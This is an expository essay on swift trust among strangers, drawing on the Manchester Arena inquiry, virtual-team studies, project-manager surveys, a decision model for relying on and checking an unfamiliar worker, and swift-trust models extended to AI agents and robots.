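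Firefighters had suitable stretchers and the training to help. Their first engine reached the station at 00:36, two hours after the explosion and 57 minutes after the last living casualty had left the City Room. According to the inquiry, most members of the other services understood too little about what firefighters can do to notice that the fire service was missing. This is a weakness of trust based on roles, because a police officer who doesn't know what firefighters would do at a bombing has no reason to wonder why they aren't doing it.

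Senior officers did not check that their subordinates had done what they should either, and almost all the senior commanders told the inquiry that this was not their job. The inquiry had some sympathy, because checking takes time and can look like distrust, but it concluded that commanders had to do it anyway. In at least two services, one person's omission could go uncorrected. The police duty officer was one such weak point, and the police had been warned. Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* reports that the officer in the same role had also been overwhelmed in an exercise a year earlier.

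The inquiry did not study trust, and its findings don't show that anyone trusted too much or too little. Some plans were unclear or unknown to the people who needed them, and a duty officer had too much to do. These problems could have caused the same failures among close friends. Still, the strangers who carried casualties out together could see what needed doing and who was doing it, while the commanders had to assume that other services were where they should be.

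In its *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service admits to "a complete failure in multi-agency working" on the night of the bombing. The emergency services now have a dedicated radio channel open at all hours. An inter-agency liaison officer also works beside the police duty officer, so the duty officer is no longer solely responsible for remembering to tell the other services.

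## Why does early trust in distributed teams break so easily?

During the British rail-crash exercise, tactical commanders communicated best once they had decided to stay together between meetings. Members of a global virtual team can't do this because they live in different countries. They join up for one project and do nearly all their work by email or other text. Researchers have repeatedly found high trust at the start of such projects, but have also seen it disappear.

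### Teams that worked by email

*Is Anybody Out There?* (Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner, 1998) followed 75 teams for eight weeks, each with four to six members living in different countries. For two weeks the teams did exercises designed to build trust. The exercises had a statistically significant effect on how able, honest and benevolent members thought their teammates were, though the effect may have been small. Some of the benefit may have come from the contact between strangers that the exercises prompted, rather than from their content. A later survey of project managers found that active trust-building had little effect.

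In the early weeks, trust depended most on whether teammates seemed to have integrity and least on whether they seemed benevolent, much as Mayer and colleagues had expected. Perceived ability mattered less as the project went on, perhaps because one competent draft shows that a teammate is skilled but not whether the next draft will arrive on time. A member's own propensity to trust had a constant effect throughout.

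Jarvenpaa and colleagues then read the emails of six teams, the three with the highest trust and the three with the lowest. The high-trust teams used several strategies that the low-trust teams rarely or never used, and the researchers saw signs of swift trust in these strategies. Drawing on this research, Robert and colleagues advise virtual teams to write often and regularly and to share what they have produced.

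It is less clear that writing this way *causes* trust. People who already trust their teammates probably find it easier to send them an unfinished draft, so the emails could result from trust as much as create it. Comparing only the three best and three worst teams also makes the contrast look sharper than it would across all 75. The exercises are better evidence that early communication matters, since the researchers introduced them deliberately.

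*Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* (Jarvenpaa and Leidner, 1999), a series of case studies, is the main source for the claim that this kind of trust is fragile. The team members differed in location and culture, shared a challenging project and had no practical or affordable way to communicate except by computer. Jarvenpaa and Leidner concluded that such teams may experience a form of swift trust, but that it "appears to be very fragile and temporal".

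"Fragile" and "temporal" describe different weaknesses in trust. Fragile trust breaks under a small strain, such as one missed deadline. Temporal trust lasts only for a while, even if nothing goes wrong, so a team's trust could survive every mishap and still fade before the project ends.

Jarvenpaa and Leidner wrote cautiously, as case studies require, that teams "may" experience swift trust and that certain communication behaviours "might" help it develop. Later writers have sometimes dropped this caution. Robert and colleagues, for instance, tell managers simply that swift trust is fragile and temporary.

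### What a missing reply means

Much of the fragility probably comes from teammates not knowing each other's circumstances. Cramton (2001), in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration*, studied 13 geographically dispersed teams and traced many of their difficulties to a shortage of mutual knowledge, which is knowledge that people share and know they share. She borrows an example from the communication theorist Herbert Clark of looking at a rare shell on a beach with his son. Each knows that the other has seen the shell, so if they agree to meet at the same place in an hour, neither needs to explain where that is.

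Colleagues who share a building pick up this kind of knowledge without trying, because they attend the same meetings and travel the same streets. A distributed team has to get it from messages, which are a poor source. Cramton cites research showing that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook what only one member knows. In three experiments, groups that used live text conferencing exchanged even less information than groups that met in person. A local holiday or a failing internet connection is the sort of fact that only one member of a distributed team knows, and that member may not think to mention it.

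More time may reduce the problem. In another experiment that Cramton describes, distributed groups of students at three American universities had three weeks for discussion, while groups in the same room had 25 minutes. The distributed groups shared less of the information that only one member had, but the difference was not statistically significant. The task was also fairly simple, and the researchers had given the students the relevant facts in a packet.

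Of the five problems Cramton identified in her teams, silence bears most directly on trust. Suppose someone sends a draft to four teammates and hears nothing for three days. They may be reading it carefully, or they may like it and see no need to say so. One may be ill, and another may have stopped working on the project. *Contextual Influence on Attribution Accuracy* gives similar examples, such as a colleague who is deep in thought or one whose connection has failed again, and notes that all of Cramton's teams had at least some trouble interpreting silence.

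On a film set, the sender could walk over and look. People in conversation also nod or murmur to show they have understood, and they depend on this more than they realise. According to research that Cramton cites, delaying such feedback by 1.6 seconds makes it harder for a speaker to refer to things efficiently. In an email project, the delay can last days.

People who have to guess why a teammate is silent may blame the teammate's character when the real cause is the teammate's situation. Cramton illustrates this with experiments in which Rolv Blakar and his colleagues gave two members of a family maps of the same city. One person described a marked route for the other to follow, but neither knew that the maps differed in ways that made the task impossible. When it went wrong, some people blamed their own explanation, and some blamed their partner ("You give damned bad explanations!"). Others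 correctly began to doubt the maps.

Members of distributed teams each have different information and may not know it. Cramton argues that these hidden differences make people more likely to blame each other. Each person's reaction can then make the other trust them less. For example, someone sends a draft while a teammate is ill and gets no reply. The sender decides that the others don't care, and puts less effort into the next draft or stops writing. The teammate comes back, finds that the messages have dried up, and draws the same conclusion about the sender, so both lose trust although neither has done anything to deserve it.

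Text also gives people few clues about who their teammates are. According to one theory that Cramton discusses, they read too much into these clues and sort strangers into groups on very little evidence. This can lead them to favour a stranger who seems to belong to their own group, but it can also produce swift distrust. Cramton quotes an earlier account of dispersed work in which people at sites only a few kilometres apart began to talk about "us and them".

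Suspicion of a silent teammate is sometimes correct. Robert and colleagues note that absenteeism and loafing are common in short virtual projects, so a long silence is some evidence that a teammate has stopped working. But this evidence is much weaker than it seems to the person waiting.

### From first impressions to observed conduct

Early trust also rests on little knowledge of the particular people in the team. In their experiment with imaginary teammates, Robert and colleagues tested how much people would trust someone they knew almost nothing about. The participants, 203 business undergraduates, took a sham perception test based on optical illusions by M. C. Escher. Whatever they answered, the researchers told them that they were "grounding-oriented". The participants then read about three students with similar backgrounds, Tom, Jane and Peter, and learned that Tom was grounding-oriented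 too.

Before participants knew anything about how the three behaved, their trust depended partly on their own disposition (a weight of 0.32 in the researchers' statistical model, where 0 means no effect) and partly on how much they favoured grounding-oriented people (0.13). The second effect is small, but it came from a label the researchers had made up that day. Real categories such as occupation or gender may well have more influence.

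Participants then read a transcript of the three students working on a project. Jane kept her promises, but her work contained errors. Peter was highly skilled, but he finished late and showed no concern for the team. Tom was kind to everyone but showed little ability or integrity. After participants read the transcript, the weights of disposition and the label fell almost to zero. Perceived ability mattered most, at 0.42, followed by integrity at 0.30 and benevolence at 0.14. The order of ability and integrity is uncertain, because participants who thought a character able usually also thought the character honest.

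The basis of trust can change without trust itself falling. Someone who first trusts Peter out of general optimism, and later because of his skill, has trusted him the whole time. The label's quick loss of influence is therefore not necessarily a further sign that swift trust is fragile, although Robert and colleagues interpret it that way. After participants had read the transcript, their first impression still had a weight of 0.22 on their willingness to rely on the characters. A teammate who makes a bad first impression may therefore have to do better work than others to earn the same trust.

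These results conflict with the 1998 study. In the email teams, propensity to trust kept its influence throughout the project while ability lost some, but in the experiment propensity to trust faded and ability mattered most. This may be because the experiment's transcript showed exactly what each character had done, whereas members of a real email team see only part of each other's conduct and fill in the rest, which leaves more room for their own propensity to trust. The experiment also ended after about 45 minutes, so it covers the period when people first learn how able a teammate is, but not the weeks that follow.

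Robert and colleagues also found that distance makes the same project look riskier. Some participants read the transcript as a series of face-to-face meetings, and others read the same words as emails between students in different places. The email group rated the project's risk at 4.17 on average, compared with 3.75 for the face-to-face group. The gap was wider before they read the transcript, when they had only a description of the project: 3.43 compared with 2.69. If people rely on others only while trust outweighs the risk they see, a smaller loss of trust is enough to stop them when they work at a distance.

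The participants judged characters on a page, and none of them had to wait three days for an answer. The researchers also counted each person's ratings of Tom, Jane and Peter as three separate cases, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

### When early trust lasts

Early trust does not always break. *The space between* reports on 71 international student teams from four universities in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Russia. Trust started relatively high and generally did not change during the projects. In teams that received negative feedback on their performance, both trust and members' views of how trustworthy their teammates were fell significantly.

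This suggests that early trust can last for a whole project if nothing challenges it. A fall in trust may not always be a failure, though. Members who learn that their team's work is poor have good reason to rely on each other less, and trust that survived any amount of bad news would be badly calibrated. But feedback on a team's performance doesn't show who was at fault, so members may blame the wrong person, much as they do when a message goes unanswered.

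Trust may also affect teams differently at different stages. Jarvenpaa, Shaw and Staples (2004), in *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust*, found that early on, members who thought their teammates trustworthy had more trust in the team and saw it as more cohesive. Later, trust acted indirectly, by changing the relationship between how the team communicated and what its members thought of it. In a second study, the effects of trust again varied with the situation.

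The later pattern fits what Cramton observed about silence. If trust affects how people interpret messages, a member who trusts the team may assume a quiet week is due to exams, while one who doesn't may see it as proof that nobody cares. However, the first study measured outcomes through members' perceptions, so it does not show that trust improved the work.

Most of the people in this research were students. The 2004 research, for example, included a field experiment with 94 six-person student teams, in which no two teammates came from the same university or home country. Such teams are useful to researchers because the members are strangers, but they lack much of what supports trust on a film set. Everyone arrives as a student, so teammates can't infer much about each other's abilities from their roles. They are also unlikely to meet again or to share a labour market where word of a missed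 deadline would spread. Professionals with clear roles and a reputation to protect might give a silent colleague more time, though they would also lose more if the colleague had stopped working.

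## Which grounds for early trust matter most?

Professional project teams, unlike the student teams that worked by email, usually offer several grounds for early trust, so researchers can compare those grounds. Kroeger and colleagues did this with an online questionnaire that a professional association advertised to project managers in 2014. The 172 respondents included both managers in charge of projects and team members with some responsibility for one.

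Each respondent recalled the last project they had finished and rated how benevolent, able and honest their colleagues had seemed early on. The average rating was above 5 on all three seven-point scales, so early trust was common, at least as people remembered it. Respondents also rated seven possible grounds for trust, all based on ideas in the 1996 chapter.

### Seven grounds compared

The numbers below are standardised coefficients. Each one is the difference in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a ground, with the other grounds, and details such as age and project size, held constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

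| Ground | What it meant in the survey | Benevolence | Ability | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role clarity | People knew who was responsible for what, whom they reported to and how to pass on important information | 0.24* | 0.50* | 0.45* |
| Shadow of the future | The respondent expected, and wanted, to work with the same people again | 0.43* | 0.29* | 0.31* |
| Reputation | The respondent judged new colleagues by their past projects or by what others said about them | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.05 |
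| Institutional categories | The respondent judged new colleagues by their qualifications or professional memberships | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Trusting disposition | The respondent thought most people honest and dependable | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Active trust-building | The respondent put colleagues on the spot early to see what they were really like | −0.19* | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Acting as if trust existed | The respondent trusted new colleagues until better evidence arrived | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

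Only role clarity and the shadow of the future (the expectation of meeting again) predicted all three kinds of trust. Respondents who rated role clarity one point higher rated colleagues' ability about 0.4 points higher. Role clarity was most strongly linked to trust in colleagues' ability and integrity, and the shadow of the future to trust in their benevolence. This makes some sense, because it is easier to tell whether people are competent and keep their word when you know their job, and people who expect to meet again have a reason to treat each other well.

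Reputation predicted only ability, and only weakly. Kroeger and colleagues suggest that reputation can be enough to convince people that a stranger is skilled, but that they need fuller information from someone they already trust before they believe the stranger is kind or honest. Qualifications and memberships correlated weakly with ability (0.20), but this link disappeared when the model included the other grounds.

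The same happened to a trusting disposition, although its simple correlations with trust were 0.26 to 0.32. Trusting people also tended to report clearer roles and to expect more future work together. Kroeger and colleagues conclude that disposition has no discernible effect of its own. But if trusting people see roles as clearer *because* they are trusting, holding role clarity constant hides part of disposition's effect. In the email teams and in the experiment with imaginary teammates, disposition did affect early trust.

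Kroeger and colleagues give two different results for active trust-building. In the text, they report a positive link with ability of 0.16. In their results table, that link is −0.07 and not significant, and 0.16 appears in the row for reputation. The table also shows a significant negative link with benevolence, which they don't mention in the text. The table is probably right, since the simple correlations between active trust-building and trust were also negative, at −0.32 for benevolence, −0.17 for ability and −0.18 for integrity.

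Kroeger and colleagues advise people assembling a team to choose members who are likely to work together again, and to decide and announce members' roles before the team first meets. They say the findings "decisively resolve" the debate in favour of imported trust over trust that members build themselves, but one survey isn't enough to settle that debate.

### Problems with the survey

Each respondent rated both the trust and its possible causes after the project had ended, so fond memories could raise both ratings, as in the survey of humanitarian workers. Kroeger and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in two ways. They found that no single factor dominated the answers (the largest explained 21% of the variation), and that an unrelated question, about whether the project had needed creative thinking, had no significant link with trust or its grounds. These checks can detect respondents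 who agree with everything, but they are less likely to detect the effect of fond memories, which could improve the ratings of colleagues and roles without affecting an answer about creativity.

The result for the shadow of the future is especially doubtful. In theory, the prospect of working together again makes people behave well from the start. But the survey asked about this prospect at the end, when respondents already knew how their colleagues had behaved, and people are more likely to work again with colleagues who behaved well. Kroeger and colleagues repeated the analysis without the question about *wanting* to work together again, and the results hardly changed. However, the remaining question, about how likely they were to work together again, was also asked at the end.

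The role clarity result is easier to believe because it fits the fieldwork with emergency liaison officers and, less directly, the hospital pods, which made clear who was working with whom.

The survey may also underestimate how much reputation and qualifications matter. Respondents reported how far these had helped them judge "whether or not" they could trust a colleague. A manager who heard from a former client that a colleague was unreliable should have agreed with the statement about reputation, and so should a manager who heard only praise. The answers therefore measure how much people used such information, but not whether it was good or bad.

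Reputation looks much more important when researchers do separate favorable information from unfavorable. In *Is This Even Relevant?*, Capiola, Fox and colleagues asked 50 people online to imagine running security at a public venue with a partner they had never met. Participants saw one fact about the partner at a time and said whether it was relevant. If it was, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to rely on the partner. Those who thought reputation relevant gave a partner with a good reputation 5.82 on average, and one with a bad reputation 2.26. Partners with a five-star rating averaged 6.23, and those with a one-star rating 1.67. Whether the partner claimed to be an expert made little difference, and only eight people considered it relevant either way.

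But reputation probably has less effect in ordinary work than it did in the experiment. The participants had no other information to judge by and nothing at stake, and they compared extremes. On a real project, someone has usually screened out the one-star candidates, so the remaining differences in reputation are smaller.

Acting as if trust existed had the highest average rating of the seven grounds, at 5.30, even though it predicted nothing. The survey used one question each to measure this ground and active trust-building. Single questions tend to give less reliable answers than sets of three, which makes real links harder to detect.

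An experiment gives more support to the idea that such trust can lead to the conduct people hope for. Campagna (2011), in *The Accuracy of Initial Trust Judgments*, gave negotiators false feedback about how their partners had answered a questionnaire on ethical negotiating tactics. Negotiators with more initial trust behaved more trustingly, and their partners behaved in a more trustworthy way in return, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two. However, the false feedback did not affect the deals they reached or a game they played afterwards.

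Some of the trust in the survey may not have been swift either. Kroeger and colleagues measured trust by asking whether teammates had kept their promises and succeeded at what they tried, which people can judge only after the team has done some work. About a quarter of respondents had also worked with more than half of their team before, although this had little relation to how much they trusted it.

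### Early communication again

The result for active trust-building may not conflict with the research on email teams, which suggested that early communication helps. The survey item was about putting people on the spot, which is a way of testing them. A manager who opened a project with introductions and shared early drafts might well have disagreed with that item. One of the three questions about role clarity was about whether people knew how to communicate important information, so some of what virtual-team researchers would call good early communication counts as role clarity here.

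The settings differed too. A project manager can assign roles before anyone meets, while the students had to work out by email who would do what. Frequent messages may have helped the students largely because they had no other way to find this out. Distance alone is a weaker explanation, because within the survey, the share of colleagues that respondents regularly saw in person had almost no relation to trust.

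Reverse causation could affect the two bodies of research in opposite directions. Managers who already distrust a team have more reason to test people, which would make active trust-building look harmful. In the email teams, existing trust may have made communication look more helpful than it was. Memory may add to the difference, since managers looking back on a finished project may remember who had which job better than they remember the first week's messages.

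Timing may matter as well. In *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, Robert and colleagues argue that the trust people form before they interact is different from the trust they build through interaction, and that the two develop differently. If so, roles and reputations could account for most of the trust formed beforehand, and communication for more of the trust built through interaction. The survey can't test this idea because its measure of trust combines the two. Its results give little reason to discourage early communication, but they offer some weak evidence against starting a project by testing people.

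Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge that swift trust probably works differently outside project management. *Swift Trust in Temporary Systems*, the 2025 review in *Small Group Research*, sorts evidence from several disciplines by type of team, which is sensible because the most useful ground for trust may vary by type. For example, reputation can't help much in a team where nobody has one, and clear roles add little if everyone has the same role.

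### Was the trust deserved?

A better survey could fix most of these problems and still not measure whether trust was deserved. Kroeger and colleagues measured only how much people trusted their coworkers, so a manager who trusted an incompetent engineer counts the same as one who trusted an excellent engineer. The ranking therefore shows which grounds go with more trust, but a ground can increase trust without making it more accurate. The label that Robert and colleagues invented for their experiment increased trust even though it had no connection with how the imaginary teammates behaved.

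Deadlines may work in a similar way. *Will Time Pressure Stimulate Shared Leadership In Temporary Teams?* reports that among 95 people in 28 temporary teams, greater time pressure predicted more swift trust, especially among people with political skill (roughly, the ability to read and influence others). Swift trust in turn helped explain why teams under pressure shared leadership. This fits the 1996 theory, but a deadline is no evidence that a teammate is able or honest. If pressure makes people trust careless teammates as readily as careful ones, it will also lead to more misplaced trust.

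Laboratory research has also concentrated on how trust arises. In *A Review of Experimental Research on Organizational Trust*, Schilke, Powell and Schweitzer examined 204 experiments published up to 2020 in eleven journals. Of these, 179 treated trust or something close to it as the outcome, 14 varied trust to see what it led to, and 11 did both. Schilke and colleagues note that researchers often presume trust is beneficial, and call for more work on the hazards of misplaced trust.

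To measure accuracy, researchers have to record what the trusted person does as well as how much others trust them. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combines six studies that did this, with a total of about 700 students. The students talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. In the original version of the study, two players who cooperated got $2 each and two who defected got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Anyone planning to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative during the conversation.

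The students also predicted whether their partners would cooperate. The odds that they predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who defected. Their predictions were better than chance, but many were wrong, and they expected cooperation more often than it occurred. The results also varied considerably between the six studies, one of which found no sign of accuracy. Still, a short conversation gave people some information about strangers who had a motive to mislead them.

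Schilke and Huang tested the value of such contact in *Worthy of swift trust?* (2018). They counted a decision as accurate if people trusted a partner who honored that trust or withheld trust from one who would have betrayed it. In two experiments, brief contact beforehand made decisions more accurate, partly because it led people to consider the partner's point of view. In a third, the benefit came from what people heard rather than what they saw. Early conversation may therefore be worth having even in teams where it doesn't raise trust, because it can help members decide whom to trust.

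Researchers sometimes use a weaker test of accuracy, checking whether a first impression agrees with a later one. Campagna surveyed temporary teams of first-year MBA students three times, about six weeks apart. Their judgements of each other's integrity and benevolence stayed fairly stable, while their judgements of ability changed more. But a stable judgement can be wrong throughout. In Campagna's negotiation experiment, for example, people's impressions after the negotiation still reflected the false feedback they had received before it.

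High trust may not even be a good sign of team performance. *Healthy Suspicion* describes an experiment in which 40 teams made routine and nonroutine decisions under low or high swift trust. It argues that members who trust each other less examine information more carefully, which helps in unfamiliar situations. On the scales Kroeger and colleagues used, a less trusting team would simply have scored lower.

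## When is it right to rely on a stranger?

The decision to rely on a stranger depends on both whether they deserve trust and what there is to gain and lose. Suppose a gaffer has to rig a lamp over an empty corner of the set and could give the job to a grip nobody knows. If the grip does it well, the gaffer saves ten minutes. If the grip does it badly, the lamp comes down during a take and the crew loses 90 minutes. The gaffer can also rig the lamp alone, which neither saves nor loses any time.

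### Relying, checking or doing without

Let *p* be the probability that the grip succeeds, *b* the gain from success and *c* the cost of failure. Relying on the grip without checking is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Doing without the grip is worth zero, so unchecked reliance is better when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, or

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

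With *b* = 10 and *c* = 90, the threshold is 0.9. Relying on a grip who gets eight lamps in ten right would lose the gaffer ten minutes per lamp on average. If a failure wasted only ten minutes, the threshold would be 0.5.

The gaffer could also inspect the lamp before anyone switches it on. Assume for now that the inspection is perfect, so it catches every fault and never rejects good work, and that it costs *k*. If there is a fault, the gaffer rigs the lamp alone and loses only the time spent inspecting. Checked reliance is therefore worth *pb* − *k*, which is (1 − *p*)*c* − *k* more than unchecked reliance. The check pays when *k* < (1 − *p*)*c*, meaning that it costs less than the average loss it prevents. For an inspection that takes two minutes, the values in minutes are:

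| Probability of success | Unchecked | Checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −80 | −1 | Do without the grip |
| 0.80 | −10 | 6 | Rely and check |
| 0.95 | 5 | 7.5 | Rely and check |
| 0.99 | 9 | 7.9 | Rely without checking |

Inspecting the lamp makes the grip worth using at any probability above *k*/*b*, which is 0.2, and stops being worthwhile at about 0.978. If the inspection took more than nine minutes, it would never be the best choice, however good or bad the grip. A quick, perfect check lowers the probability a stranger has to meet from 0.9 to 0.2. This may partly explain why visible work helps film crews so much. The sound mixer on the horror film, for example, needed no special effort to notice that the marker was missing.

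The model can also be used to estimate the time lost to badly calibrated trust. A gaffer who believes the grip succeeds 99% of the time, when the true rate is 80%, will skip the inspection and lose ten minutes per lamp instead of gaining six. The opposite mistake loses only 1.1 minutes, because the gaffer inspects a lamp that hardly needed it. A gaffer suspicious enough to refuse the grip altogether would lose nine minutes per lamp.

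Trust also has to be accurate for each person, not only on average. If half the grips succeed 99% of the time and the other half 91%, a gaffer who expects 95% from all of them will waste time inspecting the better half. Lee and See call the ability to distinguish such differences resolution. They also want trust to change as a system's abilities change from one moment to the next. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

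A person's general readiness to trust is a poor guide to how well they judge when to rely on a stranger. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

### Fragile trust

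Two gaffers can both estimate a 0.95 probability that a grip will rig a lamp successfully, but with very different confidence. One has watched the grip rig many lamps, while the other has only heard that grips on this kind of production are usually good. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, represents this difference using two numbers, α for evidence of success and β for evidence of failure. The estimated probability of success is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β is the weight of the evidence. Each success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β.

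*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses the beta distribution to rate online buyers and sellers from reports about their past transactions. Someone without any ratings starts at Beta(1, 1), which gives an estimated 0.5 probability of good behavior in the next transaction. Seven good reports and one bad one produce Beta(8, 2), which raises the estimate to 0.8.

Suppose the first gaffer's belief is Beta(19, 1), which someone who started at Beta(1, 1) would reach after 18 successes in a row. The second gaffer's belief is Beta(1.9, 0.1), which has the same estimate but a tenth of the weight. After the grip makes a mistake, the first belief becomes Beta(19, 2), and its estimate falls to 19/21, or about 0.905. The second becomes Beta(1.9, 1.1), and its estimate falls to 1.9/3, or about 0.633. If nobody can inspect the lamps, the threshold is 0.9, so the first gaffer should keep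 relying on the grip and the second should stop.

Trust is fragile in this sense when the estimate is above the threshold but a single failure would take it below. With an estimate of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.9, trust is fragile if the weight is less than 18. Fragility depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. If a failure wasted only ten minutes, the threshold would be 0.5, and the second gaffer's estimate would stay above it after the mistake too.

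The lighter belief falls so far because it gives a 69% chance that the grip succeeds more than 99 times in 100, compared with 17% for the heavier belief. The second gaffer mostly thinks the grip practically never fails, and one failure is strong evidence against that.

Fragile trust is also hard to rebuild. The second gaffer would need to see nine successes in a row before the estimate rose above 0.9 again, but a gaffer who has stopped using the grip won't see any. A quick inspection solves much of this problem. Even when the estimate is 0.633, using the grip and checking the work is worth about 4.3 minutes per lamp, and every lamp the grip rigs adds to the evidence.

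The second gaffer isn't being irrational, because someone with little evidence *should* change their mind quickly. The early trust that broke so easily in email teams may often have rested on little evidence too. More evidence makes trust sturdier, preferably if it comes from several sources. Lee and See report that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. Jøsang and Ismail's method suggests one reason, because it adds up the evidence from different sources. But it assumes that the reports are independent. If two foremen praise a grip and the second is repeating what the first said, they should count as one source.

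Trust can also fade without any failure. Because people change, Jøsang and Ismail include a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old reports each time a new one arrives. If each new report cuts the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth, even an endless run of good reports cannot raise the estimate above about 0.857, so nobody judged this way could qualify for unchecked reliance at a threshold of 0.9.

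### Does checking backfire?

The model accounts for the time a check takes, but people may also resent being checked. The Manchester Arena Inquiry accepted that checking on subordinates can look like distrust, and a grip who feels distrusted may do worse work. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested a version of this objection. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum transfer or leave the agent free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

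Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, even though a principal should always set one if agents are purely selfish and give only what they must. When the principal could require at least 5 points, agents gave an average of 12.2 if the minimum was imposed and 25.1 if it was not. The averages were 17.5 and 23.0 for a minimum of 10, and 25.4 and 26.7 for a minimum of 20. The strictest rule did less harm because it forced the least generous agents to give more. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust.

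Effects this large would matter to the gaffer. At a success rate of 0.95, checking beats not checking by 2.5 minutes, but that advantage disappears if resentment makes a successful job about 26% less valuable. The agents gave 24% less when the minimum was 10 and about half as much when it was 5. If resentment reduced the job's value by the same proportions, the inspection would be just worthwhile in the first case and a mistake in the second. The comparison is loose, though, because a minimum limits what someone may choose, whereas an inspection only looks at what they have done.

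Later experiments found the same reaction, but it was usually weaker. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the low- and medium-minimum versions four times with 476 students. The results largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine its benefits. In a further experiment, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs outweighed the benefits. People may therefore overstate how much control would put them off when their answers don't affect their pay, which is a reason for caution about surveys on the subject.

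How people react to control also depends on who is being controlled. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, ran an extended version of the game online with 721 working Germans. West Germans reacted against control more often than East Germans, but the difference was significant only among people born before 1980, who had lived under the two systems. Without control, East and West Germans put in very similar effort.

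Evidence from ordinary work is divided. *Is There a 'Hidden Cost of Control' in Naturally-Occurring Markets?*, a field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households, found little evidence that control has harmful effects in real labour markets. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, a large German bakery chain dropped two checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales rose, far fewer store managers left, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. But the chain had picked checklists that staff considered especially time-consuming and of little value. Under the model, such checks should be dropped even if nobody minds them, so the result doesn't show whether the gains came from less resentment or less wasted time. The gains also came only in stores where regional managers had predicted them.

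Resentment therefore adds to *k*, though probably only modestly in most cases. If people resent the distrust rather than the inspection itself, routinely inspecting every lamp should do less harm than inspecting only the newcomer's.

### Dishonest partners, weak checks and shared failures

The grip discussed so far succeeds with a fixed probability, but a dishonest partner may behave well until there is enough to gain from behaving badly. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail see a good reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in through one large fraud.

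Jøsang and Ismail's system offers partial defences against fraud. It can give more weight to reports about expensive transactions, so that a string of trivial sales counts for little, and less weight to reports from people with poor reputations. However, the fraudsters had good ratings, so their praise for each other would still have counted. Jøsang and Ismail also assume that nobody can change identity. If people can, a swindler with a bad record can start again under a new name.

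Real inspections also miss faults. If an inspection catches a fraction *d* of faults, it is worth doing when *k* < *d*(1 − *p*)*c*. At a success rate of 0.95, a two-minute inspection that catches half the faults saves 2.25 minutes on average, slightly more than the time it takes. If it also wrongly rejects one good job in ten, those rejections waste 0.95 minutes on average, and the inspection is no longer worthwhile.

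Weak checks are most dangerous with strangers whose reliability is in doubt. A perfect two-minute inspection made it reasonable to use a grip with a success rate of just over 0.2. If the inspection misses half the faults, the grip needs a success rate above about 0.855, even with no false alarms. That is close to the rate required with no inspection at all. A dishonest partner can make matters worse by learning what the inspector checks and hiding faults elsewhere.

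A second opinion helps only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose the gaffer asks another grip to inspect the lamp, and each grip misjudges 5% of knots. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one lamp in 400. If they learned the same bad knot from the same teacher, both will be wrong on the same one in 20, and the inspection adds nothing. The same problem affects a long record. Eighteen lamps that stayed up in calm weather are weak evidence about a storm, which could bring them all down at once. The problem is especially clear with copies of a single AI model, which may all have the same fault.

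## Which grounds for early trust exist for an AI agent?

A small-business owner who gives the month's invoices to an unfamiliar AI agent can look for the same things a gaffer looks for in a new grip on a film set, such as a clear role, a good reputation and a reason to behave well. Each has some counterpart for an agent, but the counterpart often lacks what makes the original informative about a person.

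### A swift trust model for robots

*Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming* (Haring, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) adapts the theory of swift trust to teams that include robots. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) lists the model's four components: environmental factors, imported information, individual trust tendencies and surface-level cues.

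Suppose a firefighter meets an unfamiliar search robot outside a collapsed building. The environment might include danger and time pressure. The firefighter's general readiness to trust is an individual tendency. Patel, Napoli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Advancing Human-Robot Teams* that surface cues are the robot's physical characteristics, and imported information is whatever has shaped the firefighter's expectations of it. With a human stranger, that information could be a certificate or a stereotype about an occupation. Webb and Hunt suggest that with a robot, it could be past dealings with the fire service that provides the robot, even if the firefighter has never seen this type of machine.

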